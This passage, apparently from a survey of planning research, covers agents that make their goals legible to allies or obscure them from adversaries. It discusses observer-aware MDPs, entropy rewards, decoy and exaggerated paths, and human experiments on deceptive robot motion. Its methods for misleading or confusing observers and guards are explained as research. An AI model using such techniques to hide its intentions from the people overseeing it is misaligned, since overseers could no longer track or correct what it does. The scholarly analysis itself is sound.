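Kulkarni and colleagues generated 30 random problems in each of six domains. Three domains were small, with three candidate goals per problem: an 8 × 8 grid, a 5 × 5 grid on which the agent pushes a box, and a 4 × 4 grid on which a battery-powered robot collects cans for recycling. The other three were five-block Blocksworld, Logistics and Driverlog, with five candidate goals per problem.

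An ally needs a different view from the adversary's but not a better one, as the sensors on the 8 × 8 grid show. The adversary sees whether each move is vertical or horizontal, while the ally sees whether it is "north or east" or "south or west". If the agent makes *v* vertical and *h* horizontal moves from a known square, then, ignoring the edges of the grid, the ally can work out which diagonal the agent is on. This leaves the ally with *v* + *h* + 1 possible squares and the adversary with (*v* + 1)(*h* + 1). After three moves up and two to the right, the ally has six possible squares and the adversary has 12.

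But the two sets of tokens together identify every move. For example, a move that is "vertical" in one set and "north or east" in the other must be north. If the adversary intercepted the ally's records, the agent could hide nothing from it. Neither planning method accounts for this possibility.

On the three small domains, the integer program achieved a higher average goal difference than the search, but its plans were longer and it took longer to run. An ordinary planner that considered only the true goal was the fastest and had the lowest goal difference. The integer program had a fixed number of steps, initially 10 or 12, so some of its advantage over the search may come from the extra actions.

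Only the search ran on the three larger domains. The table shows its goal differences. The last two rows are calculated from the averages, assuming the averages come from the runs with *k* = *j* = 3, which seems likely.

| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Driverlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goal difference | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Problems that timed out | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
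| Extra goals left for the adversary, on average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Goals left for the ally, on average | At least 2.0 | At least 2.0 | At least 1.6 |

These results are modest, since the adversary had only one or one and a half more goals to consider than the ally. Every plan left the adversary with at least three of the five goals, so the ally must have been left with about two on average and often couldn't identify the true goal. A lower *j* would have required clearer plans, at the risk of more timeouts.

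The combined search still did better than methods that serve only one observer. Kulkarni and colleagues ran the obfuscation search with no real limit on the ally's goals (*j* = 5) and the legibility search with no real requirement for the adversary's (*k* = 1). Both had lower goal differences than the combined search in all three domains. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that only the combined search rules out plans with a negative goal difference.

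This explanation doesn't seem to fit the paper's sensors. In these domains, the adversary sees only the type of each action, while the ally also sees roughly which objects it involves (for example, that the agent stacked block A or B). The ally can therefore rule out everything the adversary can, so if both start with the same belief, no plan has a negative goal difference. A more likely explanation is that the two thresholds exclude many plans with a difference of zero, such as those that leave both observers considering all five goals possible.

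### Observers who see different parts of a path

So far, the observers have received different tokens for the same action. They may also watch different places. The airport hall has its entrance in the middle of the near row and a gate in each far corner. Suppose the ally sees only the two near rows, the adversary sees only the two far rows, and both expect a shortest route.

An agent bound for the domestic gate can turn left at the entrance, walk to the side wall and then go straight up. The ally knows the goal after one step, while the adversary first sees the agent when it is one step from the gate. If the agent walked up the middle and turned at the far wall, the adversary would also identify the gate with one step left, but the ally would never find out. The early turn was the worst choice for hiding the goal when the adversary could see everything, but here it hides the goal from the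 adversary for as long as the late turn does.

Goal difference doesn't capture this advantage. The early-turning route scores 0 because both observers know the goal by the end of it. A measure for observers with different views has to depend on when each of them learns the goal.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* uses such a measure for robots that move freely in a plane. Each observer *o* has a region where it can see the robot and a *motive* *M*ₒ between −1 (fully hostile) and +1 (fully friendly). There can be any number of observers, and their regions can overlap.

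The observers expect the robot to move efficiently. If *S* is the start of the path, *Q* is the robot's current position and *C*_G is the cost of the cheapest path from a point to goal *G*, then

P(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(*C*_G(*S*) − *C*_G(*Q*))

A goal becomes more likely as the remaining cost of reaching it falls. If a movement reduces the remaining cost of reaching one goal by one unit more than it does for another, it multiplies the odds of the first goal relative to the second by *e* (about 2.7).

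For a friendly observer, the paper uses Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score for only the part of the path the observer can see. For a hostile observer, it replaces the probability of the true goal with one minus that probability, so the two scores for the same stretch of path add up to 1. The robot should maximise the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the size of that observer's motive.

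Suppose a friendly and a hostile observer see exactly the same part of the path, and let *L* be its legibility score. The total is then

*M*₊ × *L* + |*M*₋| × (1 − *L*) = |*M*₋| + (*M*₊ − |*M*₋|) × *L*

If the motives are +1 and −1, the total is 1 whatever the robot does, just as every plan has a goal difference of 0 when the observers have identical beliefs. If the motives are +1 and −0.25, the total is highest when the path is as legible as possible, so the robot should ignore the hostile observer. When two observers have the same view, the weights therefore determine which one the robot plans for, rather than producing a compromise. In the paper's tests with overlapping regions, the robot moved legibly where a +1 observer and a −0.25 observer could both see it, and headed for a decoy where the motives were −1 and +0.25.

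#### Planning with limited views

The paper's planner, DUBIOUS, starts with a straight line to the goal and repeatedly adjusts it to improve the score. It can deal with a hostile observer by having the robot either head for a decoy goal while the observer is watching or try to stay out of view.

The first test has one friendly observer who sees only part of the area.

| Path | When the observer identifies the goal | Legibility score |
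|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75% of the way | 0.222 |
| Most legible path for an observer who sees everything | Never | 0.202 |
| DUBIOUS | 65% of the way | 0.288 |

The path designed for an observer who sees everything did worse than a straight line, because it curves away from the other goals to make its own goal obvious and so misses the region where the actual observer is looking.

In another test, a hostile observer watched the area in front of the goals, so the robot had to pass through it. Both DUBIOUS paths kept the observer from identifying the goal until 82.5% of the way, compared with 80% for a decoy path designed for an observer who sees everything. The version that tries to stay out of view entered the watched area late, but then revealed its goal immediately.

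The scoring rule probably contributed to this. To make the robot avoid a hostile observer, DUBIOUS penalises it in proportion to the probability that the observer assigns to the decoy. Staying out of view removes the penalty. But if the robot can't do that, it can reduce the penalty by making its true goal obvious, when it should be hiding that goal.

Avoidance worked much better in a test with two friendly observers, whose motives were +1 and +0.25, and two hostile ones, whose motives were −0.25 and −1. The +1 observer identified the goal halfway along the path, and neither hostile observer ever did. The other three paths were the decoy version of DUBIOUS and two paths designed for observers who see everything. On all three, the −0.25 observer identified the goal but neither friendly observer did.

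These tests cover only a few hand-made layouts without obstacles, and the robot knows exactly what each observer can see. The objective also makes avoidance look better than it is, because it assumes that an observer who sees nothing assigns zero probability to the true goal. With three equally likely goals, such an observer could still guess correctly a third of the time.

Differences in what observers can see cause difficulties even when everyone is friendly. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, designed robot paths for particular observers in a restaurant. Observers with an incomplete view inferred the goal correctly for longer when the path was designed for them, but they did worse on paths designed for someone else. What observers could see mattered more than their position relative to the person the path was designed for. A robot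 that serves several tables may therefore have to make its goal less clear to one customer to make it clear to another.

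## Observers who assign probabilities to goals

The count *N* gives unlikely and likely goals equal weight. Suppose a six-step trace leaves three goals possible. The shortest plan for red takes six steps, for blue four and for green two. The plan is 3-ambiguous, but an observer who expects the agent to be efficient will doubt that it wanted green, because it could have achieved green four steps sooner.

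She can rank the goals by *extra cost*, which is the cost of the observed plan minus the cost of the cheapest plan for that goal:

P(trace | *G*) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost for *G*)

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) calls this "noisy rational" model a fairly common choice. The parameter β sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. With β = 1, the likelihoods of the trace under red, blue and green are in the ratio 1 : 0.135 : 0.018. If the goals were equally likely to begin with, dividing each number by their total, 1.154, gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

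| β | Red (no extra steps) | Blue (2 extra) | Green (4 extra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

If the model with β = 1 describes the agent correctly, an observer who guesses red will be right 87% of the time, rather than the 33% that the 1/*k* guarantee implies.

These figures also assume that the three goals have about equally many good plans. The probabilities of all the traces an agent might leave for one goal must add up to 1, so when a goal has many good plans, each plan's trace is less probable. Suppose red has eight equally short plans with different traces, while blue and green have one shortest plan each. If we count only the shortest plans when scaling the likelihoods, red's likelihood falls to 1/8, and blue becomes slightly more probable than red, at 49% to 45%.

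### When the ranking misleads

Kulkarni and colleagues use an observer that doesn't rank goals. The argument for this is that a ranking misleads the observer when the agent doesn't have to act efficiently, and an agent that hides its goal often has to waste steps.

When every action costs 1 and produces one token, all the runs that fit a trace have the same length. The extra cost is then lowest for the remaining goal whose shortest plan is longest, so the observer in the example would favour red after every trace that left all three goals possible.

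Whether she would be right depends on what agents with the other goals do. An agent that wanted green and used a 3-ambiguous plan would also need at least six steps, because no shorter trace could leave red possible. If every agent hides its goal this way, the four extra steps are due to hiding and are no evidence against green, so the objection to ranking holds. But suppose only half of all agents hide, the others take a shortest plan, and all six-step traces look the same. An agent that wants red then always leaves a six-step trace, while an agent that wants blue or green does so half the time. Red's probability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 50%, so in this case the extra steps are evidence against green.

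*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) gives a similar warning. Most methods for inferring goals assume a "keyhole" setting, in which the agent doesn't know that anyone is watching. An observer who realises that the agent is trying to manipulate her should drop that assumption.

In the original port example, the probabilities an observer assigns to the goals depend heavily on its view of the agent. The trace "acquire, load" leaves all three colours possible. An agent that wants blue or green always produces this trace. An agent that wants red has four equally good first actions, since it can load the red crate or take any of three deliveries. If it ignores the observer and picks one at random, it starts with "acquire" three-quarters of the time.

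| How the observer thinks the agent behaves | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores her and picks any efficient action | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| It hides its goal, so it always acquires first | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| It shows its goal whenever it can | 0% | 50% | 50% |

*N* is 3 in every row. Four of the six runs that fit the trace put a red crate aboard, but red never has the highest probability.

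### The observer-aware Markov decision process

Miura and Zilberstein put such beliefs inside the planning problem. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. An MDP has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less.

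An *observer-aware MDP*, or OAMDP, has three further parts:

- a set Θ of types, each a possible characteristic of the agent, such as a goal or an ability;
- a function *B* that turns the history of states and actions so far into the observer's belief, a probability for each type;
- a reward *R* that depends on this belief as well as on the state and action.

If *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*, the agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *B*(*h*ₜ)). In one example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian are approaching a crossing. The car's two possible types are "aware of the pedestrian" and "not aware". A car rewarded only for reducing travel time might brake late, but one rewarded for making its awareness obvious starts braking immediately.

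*B* is the agent's assumption about how the observer thinks, and it can be any function of the history. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use a rule that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested in 2009 and found to match people's judgements of an agent's goals well. For each goal, the observer works out the value of every action to an agent with that goal. She assumes the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), and updates her belief by Bayes' rule after every step.

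In the maze example, with two goals and β = 1, the agent chooses to step south with a probability of about 0.08 if its goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. An observer who started with even odds and saw the agent choose south would give A a probability of 62%. But the agent sometimes veers off course, and the observer sees only where it ends up, so the actual shift is smaller.

When actions always have their intended effect, this rule again gives exp(−β × extra cost), apart from a scaling factor at each step. Each action's value is below the best available value by the extra cost it adds, and multiplying the probabilities along a path adds up these extra costs in the exponent.

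### A simpler relative of a harder model

An OAMDP is easy to confuse with a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see the full state and keeps a belief about it. In an OAMDP, the agent sees everything and the belief belongs to the observer. Miura and Zilberstein derive their model from a more general one, the *interactive POMDP*, in which each agent keeps beliefs about the world and about the other agents, who may be modelling it in turn. They prove that an interactive POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

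1. The observer is passive.
2. The agent knows how the observer interprets what she sees.
3. The observer sees every state and action.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The reward depends on the observer only through her belief.

The third assumption excludes the many-to-one tokens of Kulkarni and colleagues, as Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge. The first assumption is questionable even in their example, since a pedestrian may well respond to the car. They argue that it is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian more than the pedestrian has to adapt to the car.

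These assumptions make the agent's problem easier. For an observer who updates by Bayes' rule, deciding whether some policy can reach a given value within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, provided the reward is computable in polynomial space, whereas researchers generally consider interactive POMDPs doubly exponential. The OAMDP problem is still NP-hard even if actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent must always act the same way in the same state.

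The PSPACE result and the EXPSPACE result for the framework of Kulkarni and colleagues measure difficulty against different inputs, so the lower complexity class doesn't show that probabilistic observers are easier to plan for. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a domain by its fluents, so 30 fluents can represent a billion states and a plan may be exponentially long. Miura and Zilberstein list the observer's model state by state and keep the number of steps polynomial.

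Their hardness proof also relies on an unusual reward. The proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem with one type for each variable. If the agent or chance makes a variable false, the observer rules out the matching type, so her final belief records every choice. The agent earns a reward of 1 if those choices make the formula true. Rewards for showing or hiding a goal are much simpler, and the proof doesn't settle whether they make the problem easier.

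### Different rewards for the same belief

With the states, actions and belief held fixed, a change of reward changes what the agent tries to do. Miura and Zilberstein suggest these rewards, among others:

| Aim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Legibility: show the true goal | Minus the distance between the belief and certainty of the true goal |
| Simulation: make the observer believe in a decoy goal | The probability of the decoy |
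| Dissimulation: obscure the goal | The entropy of the belief |
| Explicability: behave as the observer expects | Minus the probability that the agent is acting at random |

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief *b* it is

*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*G*) log₂ *b*(*G*)

The entropy *H* of the observer's belief is 0 when the observer is certain and log₂ *n* when *n* goals are equally likely, so 2^*H* can serve as an effective number of goals. The belief of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.64 bits. By this measure, the 3-ambiguous plan leaves the observer about as uncertain as 1.6 equally likely goals would.

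An agent can also combine rewards. In the maze, the most legible route to A detours away from B. Adding the reward for explicability shortens the detour, because moving away from both goals makes the agent look random. In another example, a robot shows that it can handle an awkward block by picking it up and putting it down. If rewarded only for showing this ability, the robot may keep picking up the block.

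### Turning a legibility reward around

Changing the sign of a legibility reward usually gives the observer a false belief rather than obfuscating the goal, even though obfuscation is supposed to be the opposite of legibility. Here are four beliefs the observer might hold when the true goal is red.

| Probability of red, blue, green | Minus the probability of red | Distance from certainty of red | Entropy in bits |
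|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the legibility reward was the probability of red, the reversed reward is highest whenever the observer has ruled out red, whether she is certain of blue or undecided between blue and green. If the legibility reward was minus the Euclidean distance, the reversed reward is highest only when she is certain of one false goal. Only entropy is highest when she spreads probability evenly over the three goals. Sreedharan and colleagues make the same distinction, scoring deception by minus the probability of the true model and obfuscation by entropy.

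The difference between confusing an observer and misleading her matters most when she might see through the attempt. Miura and Zilberstein describe an agent that heads for goal Y to hide its interest in X. An observer who expects this trick will infer that the agent's real goal is X.

With three goals, the trick still fails, but less completely. If the agent always imitates one of the two false goals, chosen at random, an observer who sees what looks like a trip to blue can rule out blue and guess between the other two. She is right half the time, compared with a third of the time if she had no information. If the agent instead chooses which goal to imitate from all three, including its real one, with equal probability, her chance falls back to a third. Kulkarni and colleagues choose a decoy true goal at random, which works the same way.

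### An observer who suspects that her list is incomplete

The observers described so far never doubt that the true goal is on their list, which makes very odd plans look legible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot whose manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. One extremely roundabout route is incompatible with delivering mail, so by the usual formula it reveals the coffee goal perfectly, but a real manager might conclude that the robot had broken down.

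Sreedharan and colleagues therefore let the observer consider several models of the agent, where a model can cover its goal, costs and abilities, and they add an *unknown model*. It stands for the possibility that none of her explanations is right. It has a small prior probability and gives every behaviour the same small likelihood. They then define three measures by what the agent tries to keep low after each step *i*, with a weight αᵢ for how much that step matters:

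- explicability: Σ αᵢ P(unknown model | first *i* steps)
- legibility: Σ αᵢ (1 − P(true goal | first *i* steps))
- predictability: Σ αᵢ (1 − P(rest of the plan | first *i* steps))

Earlier definitions are special cases. Setting the prior of the unknown model to zero and weighting early steps more heavily gives legibility as robot motion researchers understood it, including the time-weighted score. With a single known model and all the weight on the last step, the first formula reduces to the older idea of an explicable plan, one close to what the observer expected.

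The unknown model limits detours. The following table illustrates this with an original example that has two goals, red (the true one) and blue. Each has a prior of 0.49, which leaves 0.02 for the unknown model. The likelihood is exp(−extra cost) for each goal and 0.001 for the unknown model.

| Route | Extra steps for red, blue | Red, without the unknown model | Red, with it | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
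| Direct | 0, 2 | 88% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| Short detour | 2, 6 | 98% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| Long detour | 12, 18 | 99.8% | 13% | 87% |

The long detour is the most legible route if the observer does not consider the unknown model, but if she does, she mostly concludes that she has misunderstood the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues state that, in general, inexplicable plans are also illegible. Like the older formulas, the count *N* does not account for how inexplicable a plan is, so a plan can be 1-legible however strange it looks.

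An observer who knows that the agent is trying to communicate may be more forgiving of a detour, since she can attribute it to that aim. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs, which their model leaves out. The paper gives definitions and shows how they relate, but it includes no planning algorithm or experiments.

### Finding good policies

An OAMDP's reward depends on the observer's belief, which depends on the whole history, so the usual methods for MDPs don't apply directly. Miura and Zilberstein tried two general search methods on the maze, the car and a version of Blocksworld in which blocks sometimes fall. AO* builds a tree of possible futures and finds an optimal policy if it finishes. UCT runs many random simulations and concentrates on the actions that have done best so far.

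AO* did not finish within the limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory on the legibility version of the maze or on the car that had to show its awareness. UCT improved on the ordinary policy everywhere except in the explicability version of the maze, where the ordinary policy was already optimal. The reported times don't include calculating how good each action is for each goal, which the belief update requires.

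UCT approaches the best policy if it runs long enough, but has no guarantee if it stops early. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two methods with guarantees. Both replace the continuous range of beliefs with a regular grid. Grid-VI updates its estimate of future reward at every state and grid point, while Grid-RTDP focuses on the promising ones. Grid-RTDP did about as well as the existing method when stopped early.

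The number of goals limits how fine such a grid can be. If each probability is a multiple of a tenth, three goals need 66 grid points, five need 1,001 and ten need 92,378. The program has to combine each point with every state. A coarse grid may also miss jumps in the best achievable reward between neighbouring beliefs.

Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, add messages that the agent can send while it acts, with a penalty for sending them. In their maze with five goals, the agent heads north-east, which makes B and D less likely but leaves A, C and E equally likely. The message "green" fits A, C and D. If the agent waits until D has become unlikely before sending it, only A and C remain likely, and a second message, "square", then singles out C. The observer takes into account that some messages may be false.

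Adding messages leaves the problem PSPACE-complete but gives the agent more options at each step. With nine moves and five messages (including silence), the agent has 45 combinations. Miura and Zilberstein have the search choose the move and the message separately, and they report that this helps.

### Observers with a limited view

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. As in the framework of Kulkarni and colleagues, each action and its resulting state produce a token, but here the token can be random. The observer keeps a probability for every state, and each state includes the agent's goal. After each token, she updates these probabilities by considering which states could have led to it, how likely an ordinary agent was to take the necessary action, and how likely that action was to produce the token.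 Her probability for each goal is the sum of the probabilities of the states that include it.

The agent must know which tokens the observer receives. This is realistic if the agent's behavior fully determines the tokens, but less so if they are random. The observer also learns when the agent has reached its goal. She may be trying to guess something that changes along the way, so the model covers an agent that switches goals, or an observer who wants to predict the agent's next action.

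The extended model includes every OAMDP that uses Baker and colleagues' rule, and solving it is PSPACE-complete under the same conditions. The paper solves it by adapting heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable reward and runs simulations to narrow the gap between them.

The tests used small mazes in which the observer could see only some squares. The table compares HSVI's policies with that of an agent that takes the most efficient route. Scores closer to zero are better.

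| Task | Efficient agent | Observer-aware agent |
|---|---|---|
| Show the goal (left of three) | −4.12 | −3.59 |
| Show the goal (middle of three) | −3.56 | −3.10 |
| Show the goal, with the agent visible half the time | −3.26 | −3.02 |
| Be explicable | −1.51 | −1.05 |
| Make the next action predictable | −3.41 | −1.61 |
| Make the next position predictable | −8.40 | −2.46 |

The gains are a modest 7 to 13% for showing the goal and much larger for predictability. The paper emphasises a comparison with a noisier agent that sometimes makes mistakes, which makes the gains look greater. For the middle goal, the travel cost rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

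In the maze with three goals, the observer could see only one row. An agent heading for the left goal went to the leftmost visible square and returned to it several times before continuing. Each time, the observer's belief in the left goal rose. An observer who allowed for an unknown model might have wondered what the agent was doing. In another maze, the agent had only a 50% chance of being seen in each visible square. It took a longer path through more of those squares, so it was likely to be seen without having to wait.

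### Probabilistic legibility with standard planners

Planning with beliefs usually needs specialised software. The method of Persiani and Hellström, who have an existing planner generate many plans and then score each for legibility, avoids this by using ordinary planners for the observer's reasoning too. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan and the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order. The observer then compares the two costs:

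*R* = (cost of the cheapest plan) / (cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions)

The observer assigns each goal a probability proportional to exp(*R*/τ). *R* is 1 if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for that goal and falls towards 0 as they become more wasteful. A lower temperature τ means that the observer expects the agent to act more efficiently.

Because *R* is a ratio, the same number of wasted steps matters less in a long plan. For the six-step trace from the beginning of this section, *R* is 1 for red, 0.67 for blue and 0.33 for green. With τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. An observer who uses differences in cost instead gets 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the trace had 60 steps and the shortest plans took 60, 58 and 56, the ratio would give each goal a probability close to a third, while the difference would still give red 0.87. Both formulas rank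 the goals the same way here, but a plan's effective ambiguity depends on which one the observer is assumed to use, and only data about real observers could settle that.

Persiani and Hellström tested ten problems in each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. They simulated observers with incomplete information by randomly dropping between 0 and 80% of the actions and their details. In Logistics, the most legible of 200 plans scored 3.08 times as high as the optimal plan when the observer saw everything, but only 1.15 times as high when she missed 80%. In an intrusion-detection domain, the ratio rose from 1.0 to 1.16. They suspect that missing details matter less where some actions serve only one goal, and conclude that the effect is hard to predict.

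When the planner generated 50 plans instead of 200, with no penalty for length, the average gain in legibility fell to 1.31, but the chosen plans were only 1.36 times as long as the optimal ones. With the strongest penalty for length, the chosen plans were about as short as the optimal ones and only 1 or 2% more legible.

The same approach could produce ambiguous plans, although Persiani and Hellström don't test this. A program could pick whichever of the 200 plans gives the observer's belief the highest entropy. Every candidate plan reaches the true goal, so the agent couldn't keep its goal ambiguous by doing nothing. But an observer with a copy of the program could mount a replay attack.

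## How people read ambiguous behaviour

The guarantees described so far assume an observer who knows the domain, keeps track of every state that fits what she has seen, and updates her belief without mistakes. People fall short of this. That matters more for showing a goal than for hiding one, because a j-legible plan helps only an observer who does this reasoning.

Nobody seems to have tested k-ambiguous or j-legible plans on people. The closest experiments use robot motion, route planning and simulated deliveries, and most of them measure how often people guess the goal.

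### Legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) reports experiments supporting the prediction that the motion people expect can differ from the motion that best reveals a goal. A legible robot may therefore have to surprise people. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. Paths planned to be legible made the goal clearer to novices within that limit, but beyond it the motion confused them and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. This fits the idea that an observer may suspect none of her explanations is right.

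*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found in an experiment with 18 participants that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved as they expected. Motion planned only to complete the task could harm coordination.

### Ambiguous motion compared with a decoy

People who want to deceive rarely choose ambiguity. In *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), six novices drew deceptive paths for a simple on-screen robot. When there were two possible goals, 67% of the paths exaggerated the motion towards the wrong one, and only about 5% kept both goals plausible for as long as possible.

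Dragan and colleagues then compared three computer-generated paths. One exaggerated its movement towards a decoy, one stayed ambiguous and one switched between signalling each goal. Each of 313 people watched one path up to one of six points, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The exaggerated path misled people most often, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one, and all the differences were significant.

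On the ambiguous path, people named the right goal roughly half the time, as expected with two equally likely goals. But surprisingly many were very confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other, when it was moving straight up the middle. If half the observers are sure of one goal and half are sure of the other, their average belief looks like complete uncertainty, although no individual is uncertain. An agent that relies on a guard hesitating may instead meet one who acts at once and is right half the time.

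Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, found the same ranking of exaggeration and ambiguity in a different task. In their study, 320 people watched a team of agents on a 10 × 10 grid split evenly between two of three possible destinations. Each person saw the agents move ordinarily to the true destinations, ordinarily to the decoy destinations, ambiguously, or with exaggeration. Half of the participants knew that the study was about deception. At several points, participants named the two destinations and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Exaggeration produced the lowest average scores and ordinary movement to the true destinations the highest, with the clearest differences before step 16 of 20. Telling people about the deception had no consistent effect.

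A low average score doesn't show that people believed in the decoy, though. A person's score was their confidence rating if both destinations were right, half of it if one was right, and minus the rating if both were wrong. The true and decoy pairs shared one destination, so someone completely sure of the decoy pair would score 2.5, while someone who guessed with the lowest confidence would score at most 1. Dragan and colleagues measured wrong answers and people's confidence in them, which is more direct evidence that a decoy causes false beliefs.

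Chen and colleagues also found that people did better when the team was heading for destinations near the start. This held when they mirrored the map, so it wasn't a preference for one side of the screen. The 1/*k* bound still holds with such a bias because it is an average over goals, but it can be misleading for a particular goal. For example, an observer who always guesses the nearer of two goals when unsure is right half the time overall, but she is right every time the agent wants the nearer goal.

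### Repeating the same deception

A decoy works less well once people have seen it several times. In another experiment by Dragan and colleagues, 51 people played six rounds. In each round, they watched a robot follow half of its path, guessed its goal and then watched it finish. The exaggerated path misled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path misled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path misled significantly more people than the exaggerated one, but the difference over all six rounds wasn't significant.

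People therefore seem able to learn a robot's strategy from a few examples, without a copy of its planner, which a replay attack requires.

A third strategy avoided this by exaggerating towards the decoy in the first round, then choosing at random between misleading people and moving legibly. After the first round, this random choice does no better than ambiguity against a rational observer who knows the strategy, because she can be right half the time by always trusting the robot's apparent direction. In practice, the strategy misled people significantly more often than either of the others. People kept trusting the apparent direction, perhaps because it was sometimes correct. Dragan and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear over many more rounds.

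### People compared with a recognition algorithm

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested an approach closer to the probabilistic measures. Its ambiguous agent chooses moves that keep the entropy of the observer's predicted belief high while still making progress, and it drops goals from the calculation once they become implausible. The study compared this agent with an honest agent and two "irrational" agents, which give up progress towards the goal to behave in ways that make little sense for any goal.

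Liu and colleagues showed 69 people 38 partial paths each, cut off a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way along, and asked them to estimate how likely each destination was. They had warned the participants that the agent might hide its destination. After a quarter of the path, participants' accuracy was close to chance. Overall, they were less accurate than a simple recognition algorithm that ranks goals by cost, even when the agent was honest. Early in an honest agent's path, they typically thought a false destination was more likely than the real one, presumably because they expected a trick.

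The ambiguous agent had little advantage late in the path. On maps with three destinations, people who had seen three-quarters of the path guessed the ambiguous agent's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, but the difference was under three percentage points and probably noise. The deceptive agents hid their goals better when maps had five destinations. These results suggest that a planner that predicts an ideal observer's belief may use steps to hide information that a person wouldn't have noticed.

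*Examining the Effectiveness of Obfuscatory Planning Strategies through Human Observation* (Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with task plans. In the study, 160 people watched videos of a hospital robot making three deliveries. They could see where the robot went and whom it met, but not what it carried. They then had to name the provider, recipient and item for each delivery.

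| How the robot planned | People who identified no delivery |
|---|---|
| Finished one delivery before starting the next | 44% |
| Took the most efficient plan for all three | 68% |
| Favoured actions that served several deliveries | 69% |
| Alternated between deliveries | 74% |
| Added unnecessary stops | 75% |

The last three strategies were designed to obfuscate, but none did significantly better than the efficient plan. All four, including the efficient plan, were significantly harder to read than one delivery at a time. An efficient robot with several tasks already mixes them together, which does a good deal to obscure its goals unintentionally. The unnecessary stops, however, made people significantly less confident than the efficient plan did, a difference that counting correct answers would not show.

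Sullivan and colleagues argue that these findings call into question the claimed benefits of many obfuscation methods. The evidence on k-ambiguous plans is indirect, because the robot had three true goals at once and none of its strategies guaranteed that a given number of alternatives would remain possible. The task was also so hard that obfuscation could add little difficulty. The formal guarantees are meant for an observer with a computer, who could do much better than these participants.

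### How to generate a suspicious plan

The experiments so far asked people what the agent wanted, but a guard may care more about whether to intervene. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues generated plans meant to make people suspicious, so that security staff and recognition software could train on them.

They start with a classical planning domain and a set of known goals, some of them dangerous. The observer sees every action and judges the goals by cost, as in Masters and Sardina's model. Around each goal *g* there is a *radius of maximum probability*, within which *g* is certain to be the most probable goal. With *c* for the lowest cost between two states and *s*₀ for the initial state, it is

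RMP(*g*) = min over *g*′ ≠ *g* of [ *c*(*g*, *g*′) + *c*(*s*₀, *g*) − *c*(*s*₀, *g*′) ] / 2

In the airport hall, the gates are four steps apart and both are five steps from the entrance, so the radius is (4 + 5 − 5)/2 = 2. Masters and colleagues use these ideas to define three kinds of behaviour:

- *Obfuscation* keeps a dangerous goal about as probable as some other goal for as many steps as possible.
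- *Loitering* is aimless behaviour, with pauses or repeated states, at about the radius of a dangerous goal.
- *Deception* keeps some other goal at least as probable as the real one.

An exact tie in probability counts as both obfuscation and deception. The definition of obfuscation also allows the other goal to be dangerous, which would do little to reassure a guard. In the experiment, the obfuscating agent therefore had to keep at least one safe goal about as probable as the dangerous one.

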